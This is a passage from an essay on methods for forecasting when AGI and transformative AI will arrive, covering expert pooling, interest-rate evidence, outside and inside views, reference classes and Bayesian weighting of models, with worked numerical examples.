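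Shared evidence also changes the Aumann example. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) studied how to combine experts who share some information. Suppose each person moved from 10% to 40% partly because of a report they had both read. The report multiplied the odds by three, and each person's private evidence multiplied them by two. The report should be counted once, which gives odds of 1/9 × 3 × 2 × 2, or 4/3, and a pooled probability of 57%. Counting it twice gives 80%. Counting every forecaster's revision after METR's report on Anthropic as new evidence would repeat this mistake.

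Forecasters often gain more by adding a different kind of expert than by adding another good one of the same kind. Three experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 provide as much information as 2.5 independent experts. A thousand experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 provide less. For timelines, a fifth forecaster who extrapolates METR's graph adds little to the first four. An economist who has studied how firms adopt new machines may add more, even if they know less about AI.

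### What disagreement does to a forecast

Learning that equally good judges disagree should usually make a forecaster less certain. On LEAP's questions, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the pooled forecast's variance, and a forecaster who adopts only Carla's curve ignores that part of the uncertainty.

Disagreement among experts does not by itself show whether AGI is nearer or further away than a forecaster thought. If Carla puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50% and Omar puts it at 4%, and each gives the other's forecast the same weight as their own, both end up at 27%. Carla's estimate falls and Omar's rises in response to the same disagreement. It is therefore a mistake to argue that AGI must be a long way off because experts disagree, or that it will probably arrive soon for the same reason.

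Greater uncertainty can change what a forecaster should do. Suppose someone's forecast for AGI is a normal distribution with a median of 2060 and a standard deviation of 15 years. The chance of AGI by 2030 is then about 2%. Doubling the standard deviation leaves the median at 2060 but raises that chance to 16%, and the chance that AGI arrives after 2090 rises by the same amount. A forecaster with a long timeline who becomes more uncertain should therefore take the possibility of AGI in the next few years more seriously.

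Disagreement among experts isn't always a reason to widen a forecast. Some disagreements disappear once the experts use the same definition. If two experts have different evidence and can share it, the pooled forecast may be more confident than either of their original forecasts. A forecaster whose range was very wide to begin with may have already allowed for the disagreement.

### Interest rates as a pooled forecast

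Financial markets also pool opinions, giving more weight to people who risk more money. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, show when investors expect TAI. People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save now. So do people who expect to be dead. If savers hold back, borrowers must offer higher rates, so rates should rise whether investors expect TAI to go well or badly. A standard formula in economics is

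real rate = impatience + γ × growth + yearly risk of extinction

where γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With γ equal to 1 and impatience of 1% a year, 2% growth gives a real rate of 3%, and 30% growth gives 31%. When the three economists wrote, 30-year US government bonds paid only about 1.5% above inflation. They concluded that markets did not expect TAI within thirty years.

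A rough calculation shows how strong a conclusion this supports. A bond that pays out in 2056 is worth almost nothing to its owner if everyone is by then either extremely rich or dead. A probability p of TAI before then should therefore reduce the bond's price by about that fraction, which raises its yearly return by −ln(1 − p)/30:

| Chance of TAI within 30 years | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
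|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7 percentage points |
| 50% | 2.3 percentage points |
| 80% | 5.4 percentage points |

Low rates are thus good evidence that investors do not consider TAI nearly certain within thirty years, but they hardly rule out a belief in a 20% chance, because other factors can easily move rates by 0.7 points. By mid-2025 the rate had risen to roughly 2.5%. A 26% chance of TAI would explain a rise of one point, but so might heavier government borrowing.

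Critics doubt that the market would correct itself if it were wrong. An investor who expects TAI can bet on higher rates by selling long-term bonds, but this pays off only if other investors come to agree before TAI arrives. Until then the investor may lose money for years, and a bet on human extinction never pays, even if it is correct. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reply that believers could also borrow cheaply and spend the money now. They could, but few lenders will let a person borrow enough to affect world interest rates. By Yudkowsky's test, a 30-year bond price therefore deserves less deference than a share price that next month's results could prove wrong.

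Another objection is that expecting TAI might push rates down, because workers who fear losing their wages to AI have a reason to save more while they can. The three economists found across many countries that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates, but none of those countries was expecting anything like TAI. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) that long-term US bond yields tended to fall around the releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. Under the formula, this would mean that the releases made investors expect slower growth or less risk of extinction. It seems at least as likely that the formula leaves out something important about how investors respond to AI, in which case low rates are weak evidence for long timelines.

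## Weighing the outside view against the inside view

A forecaster may have a base rate that makes AGI unlikely within ten years and a technical argument that makes it likely. Combining them into one forecast takes simple arithmetic and a judgment about how much to trust each. The best evidence for trusting base rates comes from forecasting tournaments about world politics, and people disagree about how much of it applies to AI.

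### Do base rates improve forecasts?

Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament with 100 to 150 questions a year, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. Philip Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. It randomly assigned some of its volunteers to a course that took an hour at most. The course taught them to start from a reference class and its base rate, to average separate estimates, and to watch for common biases.

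The trained volunteers' Brier scores were better than the untrained volunteers' by 10% in the first year, 12% in the second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. These gains are modest, since a 10% improvement is like giving a probability of 57% instead of 55% to an event that then happens.

Because people were assigned at random, the experiment is good evidence that the course worked, but the course taught several things at once. In the first year, the project also gave another group "scenario training", which taught people to question their assumptions, identify the main causes and imagine the best and worst cases. This training is closer to the inside view, and it improved scores by 11%. So the experiment alone does not show that teaching base rates caused the improvement.

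In the fourth year, the project asked trained volunteers to tick which of the course's ten principles they had used in each explanation. Forecasts were more accurate when volunteers reported using comparison classes. Because people are poor at reporting how they reached a judgment, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, trained a program to detect comparison classes in the explanations from words such as "year", "last" and "average". In their example, a question about North Korean missile tests, one forecaster wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths to get attention when he feels ignored, while another noted that the last known launch of such a missile was in 2017.

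Forecasters who used comparison classes more often were more accurate. The correlation was 0.18 among 485 people in a 2019 tournament and 0.32 in the Good Judgment data, so comparison classes accounted for roughly 3% and 10% of the variance in accuracy. Effort may explain some of this correlation, because people who wrote longer explanations also used more comparison classes. A willingness to weigh conflicting considerations, which shows up in words like "however", predicted accuracy about as well (0.20 and 0.28).

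Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, used a language model to score 55,463 explanations from the earlier tournament for sixty patterns of reasoning. Inside-view thinking was among the strongest signs of a poor forecaster. Causal reasoning appeared in 77% of the explanations, compared with 19% for statistical reasoning, but it was not associated with lower accuracy. Thinking about causes therefore seems harmless, and the problem is probably relying only on the details of one case.

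All these questions resolved within weeks or months, and those in the 2019 tournament stayed open for an average of 97 days. Most also had an obvious reference class, such as earlier missile tests or elections. The results are a good reason to look for a base rate first, but they do not show how much weight to give it when the event is decades away and there is no agreed reference class.

### Hanson's growth modes

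The reference class problem, which philosophers have known about since the nineteenth century, is that any event belongs to many classes and its probability depends on which one a person picks. The problem matters a great deal for forecasting AI, but little for predicting whether homework will be late, because most sensible classes for homework give similar answers.

Robin Hanson puts advanced AI in a class of very broad historical changes. Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, quotes his figures:

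| Growth mode | Began | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years |
| Human hunters | 2 million BC | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 4700 BC | 860 years |
| Industry | About 1730 | 58 years at first, about 15 years now |

Growth sped up by a factor of about 150 when humans appeared, about 270 with farming, and nearly 60 with industry, counting from farming's rate to today's. If the next change is similar, the economy will double every three weeks to three months. (According to Yudkowsky, Hanson's own estimate was one to two weeks.)

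The same figures give a very rough estimate of when the next mode will begin. The first three modes lasted about 16, 9 and 7 doublings. Industry has had between 5 and 20, depending on which of its two doubling times one uses, so the next mode could be due now or more than a century away. The phase-change model in Epoch AI's review builds on Hanson's work and gives TAI an 8% chance by 2050. That estimate also depends on which statistical distribution the waiting times follow, which four cases are too few to settle.

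Hanson's deeper argument is for trusting concepts that a large community of researchers has already found useful over newly invented ones. *Model Combination and Adjustment* (Muehlhauser, 2013) quotes him as saying that it is "way too easy" to invent new mechanisms and theories. People can test such ideas on things they know well but not on the far future. This is a serious objection to any forecast that relies on self-improving AI, since nobody has observed self-improvement of this kind and the forecast needs a long chain of inferences about it.

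### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky accepts that the outside view works for homework. Suppose a student planned to finish each of the last three assignments about ten days early but finished each one only a day or two before the deadline. The student now plans to finish the next one eight days early. We can reasonably predict that the student will finish it one day early, and ignore any explanation of why this time will be different, because the past cases resemble the new one as closely as they resemble one another and have similar causes.

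Hanson's growth modes fail this test. His figures switch from measuring brain size to measuring population, and then to measuring economic output.

Yudkowsky also complains of "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the class that supports what it already believes. One user of the forum LessWrong had put AI in the class of beliefs that a new world is coming, and said no such belief had ever come true. Yudkowsky could instead put AI in a class with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, which suggests that anyone who expects things to continue roughly as before will be badly wrong. Whatever happens, somebody will be able to say afterwards that it resembled their class.

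For unprecedented events he recommends a "weak inside view", which means thinking through the causes but drawing only loose conclusions, and only where the arguments strongly favour one side.

Hanson replied in the comments that he had spent far more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments, had gone well beyond that one projection in his replies, and was not trying to end the discussion. He sees the outside and inside views as the ends of a scale. Outside views use surface features that many people already accept as useful, while inside views use more internal concepts and longer chains of inference. He asked Yudkowsky to show how well concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improvement" had worked for others who tried to use them.

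Yudkowsky is right that nobody should cite a single reference class as if it settled the question. But his alternative does not produce a date, so it cannot replace a base rate for someone who needs a date. Its loose conclusions are also hard to score against what happens, so it is difficult to tell whether his method works.

### Using several classes

Muehlhauser suggests using many reference classes, weighting each by relevance, and then adjusting the result for any specific knowledge one has. He also suggests saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that someone chose it.

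He thinks an inside view works best when people understand the causes well and have few similar cases to count. His example is processor speed, which had risen for decades through several changes of technology, so an outside view would have predicted further growth. But physics suggested that heat and power use would stop the growth around 2005, and it stopped in about 2004.

This success was less clear at the time. A researcher whom Muehlhauser asked to check reported in the comments that the industry's technical roadmaps had identified the obstacles years ahead, with quite accurate dates. But the researcher found nobody who had predicted that engineers would fail to overcome them, and the roadmaps' speed targets remained much too high until 2007. Similarly, people who name an obstacle to AGI today, such as a shortage of data, may understand it perfectly and still not know whether someone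 will find a way around it.

### Kokotajlo's objection to the term

Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) thinks the phrase "outside view" now does more harm than good. *Taboo “Outside View”* lists things people had described to him as outside views, including using reference classes, extending trends, deferring to surveys or markets, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting any claim that sounds like science fiction. His list of inside views is just as mixed, and Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model is on both lists. He guesses that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involve a reference class.

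The tournaments tested reference classes, so their results don't support relying on the feeling that a claim is too strange, even if someone calls that feeling an outside view. Kokotajlo also objects to the common practice of averaging some outside views and some inside views using intuitive weights. He says that Tetlock doesn't recommend this and that the tournaments didn't show it works.

Some readers defended the term. One argued that outside-view methods all look for patterns while inside-view methods all look at mechanisms, and that this distinction is useful even if neither group is better. That seems right as a description, but it doesn't help forecasters choose which patterns to trust. With METR's time horizons, for example, a forecaster can assume that the horizon, its growth rate, or the pace at which its growth rate is rising will stay the same. Each assumption extends the past,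 but they lead to very different predictions for 2030.

*Gears Level & Policy Level* (2017) uses the outside view to correct the inside view. In the homework case, the correction comes from the gap between when students plan to finish and when they do finish. For AI, this would mean checking how earlier technical forecasts turned out. The correction has no clear direction, because the early dates based on the brain's computing power passed without AGI, while most of the recent benchmark forecasts underestimated progress.

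### Karnofsky on the burden of proof

Holden Karnofsky tried to make the feeling that a claim is "too wild" something one can examine. On Cold Takes, he suggests that the feeling usually rests on a simple comparison that makes the claim look very unlikely. If a founder says a startup will be the next Google, the comparison is with all the other startups. That gives the claim a low starting probability, which the founder needs strong evidence to overcome.

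He had claimed a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in history, mainly because of AI. The obvious comparison is with all other centuries. If humanity's past and future together contain 1,000 to 100,000 centuries, the starting probability for any one of them is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation could last for billions of years, that probability is below 1 in 10 million.

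Karnofsky replies that this century is unusual, so it should not be treated as a random draw. If humanity has billions of years ahead of it, people alive now are among the very first. The world economy has also grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. He thinks it reasonable to expect a lasting, galaxy-wide civilisation to begin within about 1,000 centuries, which gives this century a chance of about 1 in 1,000. Raising that to 15–30% requires further evidence that is roughly 180 to 430 times more likely if his claim is true than if it is false. Starting from 1 in 10 million, the evidence would have to be millions of times more likely.

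The reply greatly lowers the burden of proof, but the burden is still heavy. Much of what makes this century unusual was also true of the last one. The comparison is also about how much a century matters, while a timeline is about when a technology arrives, so a person could expect TAI by 2060 and still think that some later century will matter more. Karnofsky relies mostly on Davidson's base rates and the history of economic growth to estimate the date. He concedes that recent steady growth makes him especially sceptical of TAI by 2036.

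### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use past technologies as their reference class. In a talk on their 2025 paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan said he expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". Although he calls AI "normal", Prospect reports that he thinks it could be as transformative as electricity or the internet.

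The argument is strongest for adoption. Factory owners had to rearrange whole buildings before electric motors raised productivity, which helps explain why the gains took two to four decades. If the same delay began with ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the gains from AI would arrive between 2042 and 2062. If it began only once AGI existed, and AGI arrived in 2030, they would arrive between 2050 and 2070. Much of the delay comes from retraining people, testing for safety, and deciding who is liable when something goes wrong, so a better model would not remove it.

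*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. People had to redesign factories around the electric motor, whereas AI that can do the work of engineers and managers might do some of the reorganising itself. AI companies can also use it in their own research without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. Supporters of the normal-technology view can answer that regulators, customers and physical experiments would still take time. This is a stronger argument against a sudden change in the economy than against a sudden improvement in AI.

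This reference class therefore provides a lot of evidence about TAI but rather little about AGI. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* interprets Narayanan as expecting gradual progress over the next few decades toward systems much like AGI, able to replace people in a great deal of work. If that reading is correct, he and his critics disagree mainly about how fast this will happen.

The table sets these classes beside Davidson's.

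| Reference class | Who proposes it | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs that a new world is coming | A LessWrong user | Nothing will happen |
| Changes in the mode of growth | Hanson | A huge jump in growth, with an 8% chance of TAI by 2050 on one calculation |
| The origin of life and of human design | Yudkowsky, to make a point | A change far larger than people expect, at no particular date |
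| Ambitious research goals and similar classes | Davidson | An 8% chance of AGI by 2036, as of 2021 |
| All centuries of human history | Sceptics whom Karnofsky answers | At most a 1 in 1,000 chance that this century is the most important |
| Major past technologies | Narayanan and Kapoor | Large effects spread over decades |

Some of these forecasts are compatible. AGI could arrive soon, as Davidson's figure allows, spread slowly for twenty years, and then produce one of Hanson's jumps in growth. Only Davidson's reference class gives a direct estimate of when AGI will arrive, so it is the natural starting point for a timeline.

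### Updating a base rate on technical evidence

One way to combine the two views is to treat the base rate as a starting point and the technical argument as evidence. Bayes's rule gives

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if AGI is near ÷ chance of the evidence if it is not)

If the base rate for AGI within ten years is 5%, the odds are 1 to 19. Evidence that is ten times as likely if AGI is near as if it is not would raise the odds to 10 to 19, a probability of about 34%.

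| How much likelier the evidence is if AGI is near | Chance of AGI within ten years |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 7% |
| 3 times | 14% |
| 10 times | 34% |
| 30 times | 61% |

The dispute is then only about the size of that factor. Suppose the evidence is the recent growth in METR's time horizons. One forecaster thinks there was an 80% chance of seeing such growth if AGI is near and only an 8% chance if it is not, which gives a factor of ten. Another doubts that benchmarks measure progress towards AGI and would have expected fast growth either way, with chances of 90% and 60%, which gives a factor of 1.5. Starting from the same base rate, the first forecaster arrives at a 34% chance that AGI is near and the second at 7%. To make progress, they should discuss how surprising this growth would be if AGI were still far off.

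A forecaster also has to include evidence against AGI being near. Epoch AI's finding that models could not match a recent human training method might be twice as likely if AGI is not near as if it is. That would halve the odds that AGI is near from 10:19 to 5:19, lowering the probability from 34% to 21%.

### Averaging two models

The other way is to treat the two views as rival models and average their forecasts. If a base-rate model gives 5% and a technical model gives 60%, equal weights give 32.5%. This is close to the 34% above only by coincidence. An average always falls between the two forecasts, whereas updating can produce a probability outside that range.

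When a forecaster averages two models, the one with the higher probability usually contributes most of the result. If the outside view gives a 5% chance of transformative AI by some date and the technical model gives 60%, someone who gives the technical model a weight of only 20% still gets 16%, and 12 of those points come from that model. To stay near 5%, a forecaster has to be almost certain that the technical model is wrong, and few of its critics claim to be that certain.

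In Epoch AI's 2023 review of timeline models, staff gave biological anchors an average weight of 50%, Davidson's base rates 28% and the phase-change model 16%, with very little for the other two. The weighted average gave a 27% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and 54% by 2100, although no outside-view model gave more than 21% by 2100. The staff also disagreed about the weights. One person gave biological anchors 42% and another gave it 83%. The chance by 2050 is about 26% with the first person's weights and about 41% with the second's.

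Averaging of this kind assumes that exactly one of the models is right. A commenter on Muehlhauser's essay cites machine learning research in which this assumption made averaging perform worse than cruder methods, and allowing for mixtures of models solved the problem. A mixture seems natural for AGI, because some of the remaining work may be predictable and some may need a new idea.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that present trends have a 60% chance of delivering enough computing and training within ten years. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that AGI needs one more breakthrough, and that the base rate for such breakthroughs is 20% in ten years. If these are independent, the chance of AGI within ten years is 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 36%. The base rate applies only to the breakthrough, for which comparable past cases are much easier to find than for AGI as a whole.

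### Letting the record set the weights

If both models have made checkable predictions, a forecaster can weight them by their track records instead of by intuition. After each result, the forecaster multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%.

Suppose an observed result had a probability of 5% under the outside-view model and 40% under the inside-view model. Multiplying equal starting weights by these probabilities gives 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 and 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20, which rescale to 11% and 89%. If the models' AGI forecasts stay at 5% and 60%, the weighted average rises from 32.5% to 54%. A forecaster who began with 90% of the weight on the outside view would end with 53% on the outside view and 47% on the inside view, and the average would rise from 10.5% to 31%.

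One result can therefore move a forecast a long way, so forecasters should be careful about what they count as a result. Several benchmark surprises with the same cause should count as little more than one. A model should also get credit only for predictions its authors made in advance, not for results they later adjusted it to fit.

A harder problem is that the two kinds of model seldom predict the same things. Davidson's method makes no predictions about benchmarks, so a high score on FrontierMath cannot count against it. It does predict how likely AGI is to arrive in a given year. If it gives a 99% chance of no AGI next year, an inside-view model gives 80%, and the two start with equal weight, then another year without AGI would shift the weights to about 55% for Davidson's method and 45% for the inside-view model.

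Some skilled forecasters have instead given more weight to the inside view. Samotsvety, a team with a strong record in forecasting contests, moved its AGI dates much earlier in an update to its September 2022 forecast. Epoch AI reports that much of the change came from relying less on outside-view models and more on inside-view ones.

### Counting the same trend twice

Both methods go wrong if the base rate already reflects the technical evidence. The versions of Davidson's model that count researchers or computation give higher probabilities than the version that counts calendar years, because investment in AI has grown so fast. Biological anchors also relies on the growth of computing.

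Suppose the 5% base rate comes from counting years, and a version that counts computation gives 10%. If a forecaster starts from 10% and multiplies the odds by the full factor of ten for technical evidence, part of which is the growth in computing, the result is 53%. But going from 5% to 10% already multiplied the odds by 2.1, so only a factor of 4.7 is left to apply, and the right answer is 34% again. To avoid counting a trend twice, a forecaster can write down what each number relies on.

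Two models that both extend computing trends will tend to agree. Their agreement looks like confirmation, even though a single stall in computing would make both wrong. Averaging them with a separate weight for each also gives the trend more influence than the forecaster may have intended.

### One forecaster's weights

After Davidson's 2021 report, a forecaster who claimed no special expertise spent about 40 hours estimating when TAI would arrive and published the full calculation on the Effective Altruism Forum. The forecaster gave 20% of the final weight to their own inside view and 80% to an outside view. Half of the outside view's weight went to a version with dates seven years later, to correct for biases. The result was a 5% chance of TAI by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 37% by 2100. The figures for AGI were 7%, 25% and 43% for the same years.

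Most of the outside view did not come from reference classes. Davidson's base rates made up 30% of it, or 24% of the whole forecast. Much of the rest came from other people's opinions, with 10% for the 2016 survey of AI researchers, 10% for people with short timelines and 10% for people with long ones. The outside view also included Kokotajlo's own forecast, with a weight of 7%. He was complaining about this mixture, and several of the people whose opinions it included had formed them from technical arguments.

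The weights also limited how much evidence about AGI could change the forecast. The inside view gave a 57% chance that AGI would *not* lead to TAI, so even if AGI were certain to arrive soon, the inside view's chance of TAI would be only 43%. After a small upward adjustment and a weight of 20%, the inside view could add at most 9.5 percentage points to the total. One commenter found the 57% very hard to believe and thought even 10% would be a stretch, because AI that could run factories and improve robots would transform the economy. The forecaster conceded that they had no especially strong reasons for the number.

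Most of the inputs are now out of date. Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected HLMI 14 years sooner than those surveyed in 2016. Davidson's figures need recalculating for the years that have passed without AGI. The inside view gave only a 30% chance that "neural networks will basically work", which looks low now that, as OpenAI announced in September 2026, such systems have solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The definition of AGI is also dated, since it only required AI to do "a significant fraction" of cognitive tasks as well as any human at no greater cost, which the commenters already thought was weak. Someone could argue that the models of 2026 meet this definition, in which case AGI has already arrived, though the forecast gave it a 7% chance by 2030.
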